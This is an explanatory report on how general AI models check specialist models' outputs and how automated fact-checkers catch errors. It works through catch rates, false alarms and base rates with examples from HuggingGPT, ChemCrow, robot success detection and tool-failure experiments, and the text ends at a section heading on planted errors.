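# General AI models supervising specialist models, and whether automated fact-checking catches errors in generated content

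## How one model checks another, and how a check is scored

Many AI systems split work between a general model, which can handle almost any request in ordinary language, and specialist models, each trained or built for a single kind of task, such as reading X-rays or moving a robot arm. The general model passes part of a job to a specialist, then reads the output and decides what to do with it. Other programs check whether the content of finished AI-generated text, images or video is true. In both cases, the quality of the final result depends on one program catching another's mistakes.

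### Two arrangements

Suppose a walker photographs a mushroom and asks a chat assistant whether it is edible. The assistant sends the photo to a model that only identifies fungi, receives a species name and a confidence score, and uses them to write an answer. The assistant is the supervising model because it chose the specialist and decides how to use the specialist's result. It probably identifies mushrooms less well than the specialist does, so repeating the work would not help much. But it can check the result against the rest of the conversation. If the walker said the mushroom was growing on a birch trunk, and the specialist named a species that grows only in meadows, the assistant can detect the conflict.

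The second arrangement is now used in scientific publishing to catch references that language models have invented. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, reports that the detection company GPTZero checked the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found 53 with fabricated citations that peer reviewers had missed. ICLR, another such conference, ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications. The conference also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

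A checker is any model or program that judges whether an output is right. It can be broader than the model it checks or far narrower, such as a program that only looks up whether a reference's identifier exists. A supervising model is also a checker when it accepts or rejects a specialist's result, so supervision and automated fact-checking can be scored with the same calculations.

### Language models, tool calls and agents

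A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and uses those probabilities to write new text a piece at a time. On its own it can only produce text. It can act through a tool call, a short structured message in a data format such as JSON that invokes an outside function, as *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a calculator, a scientific simulation and a whole desktop computer as examples of such functions.

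It may also be another model. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), a system in which a small language model directs other models, one list gives each tool's name, a description and the kinds of input it takes. If a tool is itself a language model, another language model writes its description after reading how it handled ten sampled tasks. The directing model therefore picks a specialist based on a summary of a rather small sample.

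An agent is a language model that makes such calls repeatedly and chooses its next step as it goes. In *Building effective agents*, the software developer Willison quotes Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, who reserve the word for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". They use "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has set the pattern in advance. The difference matters for checking because an agent may skip a check that a workflow can force after every specialist result.

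### Why generated text contains fluent false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace these statements to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to imitate the distribution of a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from patterns across many examples, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if every sentence in the training text was true.

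The second stage prepares the model for use, and the researchers blame the tests developers use to measure progress. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits uncertainty. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all in the requested format and all wrong. Since a wrong date looks exactly like a right one, a checker can't rely much on the wording and has to compare the statement with something else.

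### Four things to compare an output with

The first candidate is the checker's own knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. This works better than one might expect, because models often recognise a fact before they can produce it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as cures for made-up diseases, and found that during training the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. However, after further training on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as well.

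Knowledge of this kind also ends where the training data end. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) used facts chosen to lie beyond a training cutoff of 16 February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered only 24 of 103 open questions about them correctly without search. On recent misinformation, *CommunityFact* (2026) places every model that saw nothing but the claim below the weakest model with web access. (A claim is one statement, cut out of a longer text, that can be true or false by itself.)

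A checker can instead receive a document along with the claim. It then performs a source check, which tests whether the document supports the claim, not whether the document is true. A summary that matches a mistaken press release can therefore pass. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on three sets of claims. From the claim alone, the models judged between 53% and 83% of claims correctly. Adding the relevant passages raised accuracy for every model on every set, by 1 to 20 percentage points. Accuracy generally fell again when the researchers placed the same passages in the middle of unrelated text.

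In an open-web check, the checker has to find its own evidence, and that search can fail. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, checked 63 claims with the same prompt but different evidence. It labelled 81.0% of the claims correctly with no evidence, 87.3% with the correct evidence, and 38.1% with passages from an automatic search. The search used basic word matching, so the result is a better indication of how much poor evidence can hurt accuracy than of how well the search engines in current products work. Missing evidence can also mislead a checker. In tests by Kim and colleagues, agents with access to several bibliographic databases tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match for it, although individual databases routinely lack real papers.

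The last possibility is a formal rule that a program can test, such as whether a completed Sudoku is valid or whether code returns the required values. *VerifierBench* (2026) scores checks of this type, written as programs that return PASS or FAIL on an agent's work, and gives no credit when the program crashes or runs out of time. How plausible an answer sounds doesn't affect the result, but the program tests only the rule that somebody wrote. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) lists unit tests, which run code on sample inputs, among the checkers that can accept wrong answers. Code can return the right value for every sample input and still fail on another input.

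### Catch rate, keep rate and balanced accuracy

Whatever a checker compares the output with, it can be scored with two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong claims or outputs that it flags, and the keep rate is the share of right ones that it lets through. Research papers use several names for these rates, and the same name can refer to either one. Papers on source checking usually count a right claim as the "positive" case, so their true-positive rate is the keep rate and their true-negative rate is the catch rate. A paper about detecting violations may instead count a violation as the positive case, which swaps the two.

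Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can be high even when a checker is useless. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a rater who accepts every answer reaches 90% accuracy without detecting a single error, as *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) points out. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the keep rate, which for that rater are 0% and 100%, so the rater scores 50%. A checker that rejects everything also scores 50%, as *Verification Mirage* (2026) notes in its study of medical image questions.

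The choice of measure can change which checker looks better. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on the same 1,000 model responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B scores higher on plain accuracy, by 90% to 85%, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%. The Meta researchers prefer A because they want to compare how often different models break the rule, and their argument is convincing for that purpose. Someone who must read every flag by hand might still choose B. Balanced accuracy gives a percentage point of missed errors the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, though the two are seldom equally harmful in practice.

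### How many errors remain

Neither rate tells the reader of a finished text how many errors are still in it. That depends on a third number, the error rate before checking. Call it e, and write c for the catch rate and k for the keep rate. Out of all claims, a share e is wrong, and the checker misses a fraction 1 − c of those, so wrong claims that pass make up e(1 − c) of the total. A share 1 − e is right, and a fraction k of those passes, which adds (1 − e)k. The share of errors among accepted claims is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

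e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)k]

In a hypothetical example, a checker with a catch rate of 80% and a keep rate of 90% reviews 1,000 claims, 100 of which are wrong.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right claims | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All claims | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The checker accepts 830 claims, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.4%. It flags the other 170, of which 80 are wrong. The keep rate matters even to someone who cares only about the accepted claims. If it dropped to 50%, the checker would accept only 470 claims, and the same 20 errors would make up 4.3% of them.

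*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, derives the same result in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by k/(1 − c). In the example, this factor is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so odds of 9 to 1 become 40.5 to 1. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefit as "verifier gain", which is accuracy among accepted answers minus accuracy at the start. In the example, that is 97.6% minus 90%, or 7.6 points.

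Many systems send a rejected output back for another attempt. Retrying fills the gaps that rejection leaves, but 2.4% of delivered outputs are still wrong if every attempt has the same 10% chance of being wrong and the system stops at the first one the checker accepts. Iyengar proves more generally that as the number of attempts grows, the success rate levels off at the share of accepted outputs that are right, and that only a better checker or generator can raise this limit.

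### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

The value of a flag moves the other way from the quality of the accepted claims. With the same checker and different starting error rates, the figures for 1,000 claims are these:

| Wrong at the start | Flags raised | Flags that are right | Errors among accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 310 | 77% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 170 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 114 | 14% | 0.5% |
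| 1% | 107 | 7% | 0.2% |

When only 10 claims in 1,000 are wrong, the checker still wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990, and those 99 false alarms far outnumber the 8 errors it finds. Citation checkers have the same problem. Kim and colleagues consider a rate of 2% invented references realistic for a conference. At that rate, about 16% of the flags from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are correct, compared with about 4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best independent tool by this measure because it flags few references, but it misses more than half of the invented ones.

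*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) concludes that the two rates carry over from one pool of items to another, but the share of flags that are correct does not. Even the rates carry over only if the new items resemble the old ones. For example, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the genuine references in the main HALLMARK test, which covers papers from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those in a supplement covering 2024 and 2025.

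### Adding a second checker

Suppose a second checker, also with a catch rate of 80%, reads the same 1,000 claims, and the system accepts a claim only if both checkers do. The first checker misses 20 of the 100 errors. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 80% of those 20, and 4 errors pass both. If the two checkers miss the same errors, all 20 still pass.

The difference comes from shared errors, which are mistakes that two models both make more often than they would if their errors were independent. Real language models do share errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

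A second checker also raises false alarms. If it too keeps 90% of right claims, and its false alarms are independent of the first checker's, the number of right claims that survive drops from 810 after the first check to 729 after both. This loss is acceptable for many purposes if the two checkers' misses are independent, since only 4 of the 733 accepted claims (0.5%) are wrong. If their misses are identical, 20 of the 749 accepted claims (2.7%) are wrong, a slightly higher share than with the first checker alone.

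## HuggingGPT and ChemCrow: language models that direct specialist tools

Two systems from 2023 helped establish the practice of having a language model assign work to specialist models and write the final answer from their results. HuggingGPT used ChatGPT to direct models for images, speech and text, and ChemCrow gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools. Their language models are now several generations old, and current models can process images and call tools directly. But later systems still divide the work in the same way, and the two papers show in detail how much information about a specialist's work the supervising model receives.

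### HuggingGPT's four stages

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish machine-learning models, many of them built for one kind of task. In *HuggingGPT*, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023) connected ChatGPT to these models. At the time, ChatGPT could read and write only text, so it needed other models for anything involving pictures or sound.

The first stage is task planning. ChatGPT reads the request and turns it into a list of tasks, each with four slots. The "task" slot gives the type, which must come from a fixed list, and "id" gives the task a number. The "dep" slot lists the earlier tasks whose output this one needs, with −1 meaning none. The "args" slot holds the inputs, such as a text or the address of an image. ChatGPT's instructions include worked examples, one of which makes a new picture from a photo and a short text:

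| Slot | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| task | pose-detection | pose-text-to-image |
| id | 0 | 1 |
| dep | −1 | 0 |
| args | image: e3.jpg | text: "a girl reading a book"; image: the output of task 0 |

The second task needs an image that doesn't exist yet, so ChatGPT writes a placeholder that points to task 0. The program replaces the placeholder with the real file when task 0 finishes.

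In the second stage, model selection, ChatGPT chooses a specialist for each task. Hugging Face has too many models to describe in one prompt, so the program first keeps only those of the right task type. It ranks these by downloads and shows ChatGPT the descriptions of the top K, where the developer sets K. ChatGPT returns the name of one model and a reason for the choice. Shen and colleagues think downloads reflect popularity and quality "to some extent", but a download count doesn't measure how well a model handles the particular photo a user has sent.

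Ordinary software carries out the third stage, task execution. It runs independent tasks in parallel and delays any task that needs another's output until that output is ready. In the fourth stage, response generation, ChatGPT receives a record of the first three stages and writes the reply.

### One request, from photo to spoken answer

In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user supplies a photo of a person and asks for a new image that combines the person's pose with a text description, along with a spoken description of the image. ChatGPT planned six tasks: pose detection, image generation from the pose and text, object detection, image classification, image captioning and text-to-speech. It then selected a model for each.

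The pose detector had to run before the image generator, which takes the pose as an input. The object detector, the classifier and the captioner each produce a different kind of description, and the speech model needs text to turn into audio.

Suppose the captioner mistakes a book in the girl's hands for a phone, and the speech model uses that caption. The recording will contain the error before ChatGPT sees any results, because the speech model runs in the third stage and ChatGPT reads the results in the fourth. ChatGPT might still notice the error if the object detector found a book in the same picture. But it can compare the two results only because the plan happened to include several tasks that describe one image. A request for a caption alone might produce nothing to compare the caption with.

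### What ChatGPT reads at the end

For the last stage, the program gives ChatGPT the user's request, the planned tasks, the selected models and their results. The results are structured text. For example, an object detector returns the coordinates of a box around each object and the probability that its label is right, and a question-answering model returns a probability for each possible answer.

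ChatGPT can compare these results with one another and with the request, but not with the picture. The probabilities don't solve this problem, because they come from the same specialist that may have made the mistake, and a detector can give a wrong label a high probability.

None of HuggingGPT's four stages separately tests whether a specialist model was right, although Shen and colleagues write that the language model provides "a reliable decision with a confidence level". Model selection happens before there are any results to check. In the last stage, ChatGPT has to answer the user and describe the process and results, so any checking happens while it writes.

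### How often HuggingGPT planned and answered well

The final version of the HuggingGPT paper, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, evaluates planning most closely. The researchers scored the types of task in each plan but not the inputs to those tasks. On requests that needed a single task, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, chose the expected type 52.6% of the time. Two small open models, Vicuna-7b and Alpaca-7b, did so 23.9% and 6.5% of the time.

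GPT-4 had written the expected plans for that test, which makes the figures hard to interpret. The researchers also had human experts write plans for 46 complex requests. GPT-4's accuracy against the expert plans was 41.4% for chains of tasks and 58.3% for plans with branching dependencies, compared with 18.2% and 20.8% for GPT-3.5. The expected plans in the first test therefore came from a model that often disagreed with experts on complex requests. Some of those disagreements may be harmless, since more than one plan can satisfy a request.

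Human experts also rated the whole system on 130 requests. A plan passed if the system could execute it, and raters judged separately whether the plan was a rational response to the request.

| Language model | Plans that passed | Rational plans | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91.2% | 78.5% | 63.1% |
| Vicuna-13b | 79.4% | 58.4% | 15.6% |
| Alpaca-13b | 51.0% | 32.2% | 6.9% |

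With GPT-3.5 in charge, more than a third of requests went unresolved. The published rates do not show how many of those failures began with a wrong specialist result, but a rough calculation suggests that poor choices by the language model could explain most of them. Raters found 84.3% of GPT-3.5's model selections rational. If that rate also holds when the plan is rational, both the plan and the selection were rational in about 66% of requests, close to the 63% that the system resolved. The estimate is imprecise because a questionable plan can still produce an acceptable answer.

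Unlike later experiments on supervising models, the evaluation also did not include deliberately wrong specialist results to test whether ChatGPT would question them. The limitations listed in the paper are poor plans, slow responses, limits on prompt length and unpredictable output from the language model, but not mistakes by the specialists.

### ChemCrow reads each result before the next step

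Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, built ChemCrow, which gives GPT-4 access to 18 tools, including literature search, a converter from chemical names to a machine-readable notation, and a planner for chemical reactions. Unlike HuggingGPT, which writes its whole plan at the start, ChemCrow decides on one step at a time. GPT-4 writes a thought about the state of the task, calls one tool, and reads the result before writing its next thought.

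This loop lets the supervising model respond to a bad result before anything else depends on it. The clearest example is ChemCrow's use of RoboRXN, a robotic chemistry laboratory that IBM operates over the internet. RoboRXN's software tests a proposed procedure before running it and returns messages such as "not enough solvent". ChemCrow revised its procedures until the software accepted them. It then made an insect repellent and three known catalysts, and all four syntheses gave the expected compounds.

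The RoboRXN test is a formal rule that a program can apply without understanding the chemistry. It can establish that the robot is able to carry out the instructions, but not that the reaction will give the right product, so chemists had to analyse what came out. In another experiment, ChemCrow trained a small prediction model to find a new coloured compound that would absorb light most strongly at a wavelength of 369 nanometres. Chemists made the proposed molecule and measured 336 nanometres. The researchers count this as approximately the desired property, and the compound was new, but only the laboratory measurement revealed the 33-nanometre error.

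ChemCrow also has a fixed safety check that looks up whether a molecule is a known controlled chemical before proceeding, and stops if it is. The researchers warn that a good tool is useless if GPT-4 gives it the wrong input, and that an inaccurate result from a tool can lead GPT-4 to a wrong conclusion.

### A GPT-4 grader against human chemists

Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 without tools on a set of tasks they prepared with expert chemists, such as planning the synthesis of a drug, designing a molecule similar to a known one and explaining a reaction. A panel of chemists graded the answers on the correctness of the chemistry, the quality of the reasoning and how fully each answer completed the task.

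A second grader, EvaluatorGPT, also graded the same answers. It was GPT-4 instructed to act as a teacher marking students' work. It judged whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct, and it had to list strengths and weaknesses.

The chemists scored ChemCrow higher than plain GPT-4 on all three measures, but EvaluatorGPT rated plain GPT-4 higher on average. They disagreed because plain GPT-4 wrote fluent answers that looked complete but contained false chemistry. The chemists found these errors on close reading, while EvaluatorGPT usually based its grades on fluency and apparent completeness. Plain GPT-4 did better on some easy tasks, such as the synthesis of paracetamol, where it could probably recall the procedure from its training data. ChemCrow's advantage was largest on the harder tasks, which also required the most knowledge of chemistry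 to grade.

Bran and colleagues conclude that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade the answers. This explanation fits their results well. A bias towards GPT-4's own writing is a less convincing explanation, because GPT-4 also wrote ChemCrow's answers.

This result may not generalise far. The experiment used only 14 tasks, and EvaluatorGPT's instructions put less weight on factual correctness than the chemists' form did. EvaluatorGPT also relied on what it had learned in training. A GPT-4 grader with access to ChemCrow's tools could have looked up the molecules and reactions, and might have done much better.

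### Expert Orchestration adds judges and routers

HuggingGPT ranked specialists by popularity because it had no measurements of how good they were. In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose a framework called Expert Orchestration that would supply such measurements. Several of these researchers work at Martian, which develops software for choosing between language models, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

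The framework has two main parts, judges and routers. A judge is a model that assesses other models' answers on one characteristic, such as factual accuracy, legality or bias. A router is a program that selects which model should answer a user's question, based on the judges' assessments, the user's preferences, cost and speed. For example, it could send a question about recent case law to a specialist legal model and simple arithmetic to a cheap one.

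A developer can use judges in two ways, which protect against errors differently. In the first, judges grade many past answers, and the developer uses the grades to train the router to predict which model will do well on a new question. These grades are a better basis for selection than download counts, but no judge reads the answer that the user receives. In the second, several models answer the same question and a judge picks the best answer. The judge therefore reads the answer that the user receives, but each question requires several model calls. If all the answers are wrong, the user still receives a wrong one unless the judge can reject them all.

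Quirke and colleagues argue that specialist models are easier to correct than general ones. A narrow field has clearer standards for a right answer and fewer cases to test, and a change to one specialist doesn't affect the others. They also cite Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority vote is more likely to be right as the group grows, provided each voter is right more often than wrong and the voters err independently. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time, but shared errors reduce this advantage.

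*Beyond Monoliths* is a position paper that argues for a design and does not measure its catch rate. It describes the judges as independent and objective, with a deep understanding of what they evaluate. EvaluatorGPT shows why the judges need that understanding. A judge of chemical accuracy that knows too little chemistry would train the router to choose models for their fluency rather than their accuracy.

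### A controller that checks the form of a reply

In *Training-Free Multimodal Large Language Model Orchestration*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) return to HuggingGPT's original problem of connecting a language model to specialist models for images, video and speech. They want an assistant that can talk in real time and stop when the user interrupts, and they combine existing models without additional training to link them.

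The language model acts as a controller. It can issue only a small, fixed set of control tokens, short codes for actions such as "this needs the vision model" or "stop speaking". A separate program, the router, checks that each code is valid and looks up which specialist it refers to, what input that specialist needs and how long to wait. The specialist returns a text description, and the router checks that it has the required format before the system uses it.

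HuggingGPT had no such check between a specialist and the rest of the system. The check can stop a malformed reply from causing errors later, but it cannot detect a well-formed reply that is false. If the vision model describes a red car as blue, the router will accept the description as long as the format is right. The controller receives only a reference to the image, so it can't look at the car and correct the description.

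The system's memory could prolong such an error. The system stores the specialist's description of each image, video segment or stretch of audio under a unique key. When the user asks about the same image again, the system reads the stored description instead of calling the specialist again. The exact key ensures that the description belongs to the right image, but if the description is wrong, the system will keep reusing it throughout the conversation.

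Xie and colleagues report scores of 44.1% on WorldSense, a test with questions about videos and their sound, and 69.4% on MMStar, a test with questions about images. These scores combine the specialists' errors with the controller's, so we can't tell from them how many specialist errors the controller noticed. Routing took less than 12% of total response time.

### A robot has to know when a step has succeeded

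Google DeepMind (2025) introduced two Gemini Robotics models that divide the work of controlling a robot. The specialist is an action model, which turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. According to the technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), this model can control three different robots, including a humanoid, without extra training for each. The supervisor is a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics-ER, for "embodied reasoning", which plans the task and calls the action model for each step. It also judges whether each step has succeeded, a check that HuggingGPT lacked.

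*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes this judgement, known as success detection, as the choice between retrying a failed attempt and moving on to the next stage. In its example, the model uses several camera views to decide whether a blue pen is in a black pen holder. A wrong judgement makes the robot either continue as if the pen were there or repeat work it has already done.

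Adding a supervising model can improve results a great deal. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) tested an action model called π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated robot tasks. The model completed 12.8% of the tasks on its own and 48.0% when Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 directed it. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, did equally well as the supervisor. Success rates ranged from 44.3% to 53.3% across nine supervising models. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to better planning and breaking tasks into parts, so the improvement doesn't measure how well the supervising models detected failures.

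Hu, Shridhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked more directly at the value of success detection in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*. They compared three rules for when the action model should hand control back to the supervising model: at fixed intervals, after a time the supervising model estimated in advance, or when a success detector judged the instruction complete. The success detector performed consistently well, and the time estimate performed worst. When the researchers made the detector less accurate, the system tolerated moderate error, but a high error rate significantly reduced its performance.

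To make their detector as accurate as possible, the researchers gave it data about the state of the scene directly from the simulator, which a real robot would not have. In a separate comparison, the supervising model also planned better when it received simulator data on which objects were touching, which suggests that these models have trouble detecting contact in images.

### How accurate is the judgement?

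The survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes how the Gemini Robotics-ER line has developed from a reasoning model into one that directs action models. The newest version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, appeared on 30 July 2026. According to Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, it judges success from continuous video instead of the still images earlier versions used, so it can catch spills and slips as they happen. They claim it detects success more accurately than the other models they compared.

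They also report results for two related skills. In the first test, the model estimates from a video frame how far the task has progressed, choosing between five levels from 0–20% to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time. In the second, it identifies the moment of an important event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It did this with 91.3% accuracy and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. Both skills are useful for deciding when to move on, but these figures don't measure how often the model catches failed steps.

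*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, September 2026) is the most informative independent test. It contains 2,197 recordings of robot arms from 14 public sources, 1,176 of which show failures. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and the rest were staged or produced by editing. Thirteen models received the instruction and the recording and had to judge whether the attempt succeeded.

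| Model | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 77% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | general | 75% |
| GPT-4o | general | 69% |
| Guardian | trained to detect robot failures | 63% |
| RoboReward-8B | trained to detect robot failures | 62% |
| RoboFAC-7B | trained to detect robot failures | 51% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The five models trained specifically to detect robot failures all scored below the models they were built from, and below every general model except the smallest. This is probably because each had learned to recognise failures in one collection of recordings, with its own robot and camera positions, and that skill did not transfer to other collections. Two of the five labelled almost every attempt a failure.

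Accuracy depended most on what the judge had to see. Models did well when an object had visibly moved to the right or wrong place. On precise assembly, where success may depend on whether a part is fully inserted, no model scored above 60%. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that giving the supervising model information about contact helped.

When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", which lowers the share of failures they catch. One source contains only 30 recordings, all failures. Gemini 3 Flash caught 40% of them in the main test and 57% in a rerun with more predictable settings, while Gemma caught 73%. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it shows that a judge with the best average can still miss many failures.

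More reasoning didn't remove the bias, and wrong judgements tended to come with longer reasoning. A majority vote of the three best models scored 78%, against 76% for the best one alone in that comparison. This gain was much smaller than independent voters would achieve under Condorcet's theorem. Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome helped about as much, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 77.3% to 79.7%. It corrected 223 wrong judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong.

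Navasardyan and colleagues did not test Gemini Robotics-ER. It may do better than Gemini 3 Flash, since Graesser and Xu report that version 1.6 outperformed Flash on Google's own tests of success detection. But the specially trained models did poorly, which is a reason to wait for an independent comparison before assuming that the advantage holds on other robots.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google's latest action model on 10 November 2026. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, humanoid robots using the model assembled car parts at several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. This figure measures how often the robots did the job, so it doesn't show how often the system recognised a failure.

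When failures are this rare, false alarms also become a problem, as they do for citation checkers. If a robot failed 4% of its steps, and a judge caught 77% of failures and accepted 77% of successful steps, then in 1,000 steps the judge would catch 31 of the 40 failures but also reject 221 of the 960 successful steps. The robot would repeat about seven successful steps for every failure the judge caught.

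## Do supervising models notice wrong results? Two experiments

HuggingGPT's evaluation did not show what ChatGPT would do with a wrong result from a specialist. Later researchers tested this by having a language model call a tool, making sure some of the results were wrong, and counting how many errors reached the final answer. The two most detailed experiments appeared in June and September 2026. One used a specialist model's natural mistakes, and the other used errors the researchers planted. In both, the supervising models passed on a large share of the wrong results, but the findings differ on whether stronger models do this more often.

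### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Tools Fail*. They gave 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each problem came with the output of a broken calculator, which replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, and gave no error message. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy was up to 47% lower than their best accuracy without a calculator.

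When the models reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81%, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

The researchers then asked the models only to accept or reject each output, half of which were wrong. GPT-4 judged 92% of them correctly without any warning. The larger models could reject wrong outputs for most of the problems they had failed to solve, so a supervising model doesn't always need a specialist's skill to catch the specialist's errors. Smaller models did worse, and once warned, they also rejected many correct outputs. Rejections depended more on how many characters had changed than on the numerical size of the error, which suggests the models were judging how the number looked more than recalculating it.

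Sun and colleagues also tested natural errors made by the object detector and action planner of a simulated household robot. In one case, the detector mistook a tomato for an apple, and the planner then used the wrong label. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were much worse at judging these errors than at judging arithmetic. Their best F1 scores, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms, were 69 out of 100 for the detector and 65 for the planner.

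### An agent with a graph neural network

Specialist models make mistakes far more often than calculators do. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave an agent a specialist model, a graph neural network. A graph is a set of items joined by links. Here the items were about 169,000 research papers, the links were citations, and the task was to assign a paper to one of 40 subject categories.

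The network starts with a list of numbers representing each paper's text. Its first layer combines each paper's numbers with those of the papers linked to it, using weights learned in training. The second layer repeats the process, so the result also reflects papers two links away. The network then calculates a probability for each category. Wang and Vemuri trained the network and then froze it, so its predictions stayed the same whatever the agent did.

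They compared four arms:

| Arm | What it could use |
|---|---|
| Agent with the network | The paper's title and abstract, and three calls to the network: its predicted category with a confidence, a score for how likely it is to be wrong about this paper, and the probability of a link to another paper |
| Agent with a lookup | The title and abstract, up to ten linked papers with their categories where known, and the number of links |
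| Network alone | Its own prediction |
| Agent alone | The title and abstract |

Every agent could use up to 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and six tool calls per paper, so no arm of the experiment could do better simply by reading or writing more.

The main measure was agreement, the share of papers for which the agent with the network gave the same category as the network alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, agreement was between 97.6% and 99.2%, depending on the kind of paper. Working from the text alone, the same model had chosen the network's category 17% to 37% of the time. In 83% of cases, it made one call to get the predicted category and then answered, without using any of its five remaining calls to get the score that estimates whether the network is wrong.

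### What it cost to follow the network

High agreement is harmless if the tool is the best available source. To measure the cost, Wang and Vemuri used an oracle, an imaginary chooser that knows the right category and picks whichever agent's answer matches it. The oracle gap is the accuracy that such a chooser would add:

oracle gap = share of papers that at least one of the three agents got right − share that the agent with the network got right

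The results depend on how many of a paper's links lead to papers in the same category:

| Links to the same category | Agent with network | Network alone | Agent with lookup | Agent alone | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 13% | 16% | 41% | 12 points |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% | 18 points |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% | 22 points |

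In the last row, the simple lookup beat the network by 81% to 71%. If most of a paper's neighbours belong to one category, an agent can do well by choosing that category. But the agent with the network repeated the network's answer for 99.2% of these papers.

Wang and Vemuri describe this as an agent forgoing better alternatives. However, each agent had only its own tools, so the agent with the network couldn't have used the lookup. It could have relied on its own reading of the text, but that was much less accurate than the network in every row. The agent rarely checked the error score, which is better evidence of poor supervision. The oracle gap also overstates what a real system could gain, because the oracle gets credit whenever any of three answers is right.

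Agreement rose with model size, measured in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The 0.5-billion-parameter version could hardly use the tool. Agreement was 60% at 1.5 billion, 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. From 3 billion to 7 billion, the gap for papers with mostly same-category links grew from 12 to 22 points. The larger model was better at using the lookup and reading the text, but when the network was its tool, its accuracy still depended on the network's.

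The pattern also appeared in a graph of about 11,700 Wikipedia articles on computer science, where agreement was 96% to 100%. The more serious limits are that the main results come from a single family of models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, and that the prompt told the agent to call tools before answering. Because of that prompt, the experiment can show what an agent does with a tool's result, but not whether it would have called the tool without being told to.

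Two models from other families, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the network on only 53% and 60% of papers, so near-total agreement may be partly specific to Qwen models. Disagreeing with the network more often made Mistral and OLMo less accurate. They scored 32% and 36%, while the network alone scored 49%.

### Planted errors in searches, summaries and calculations

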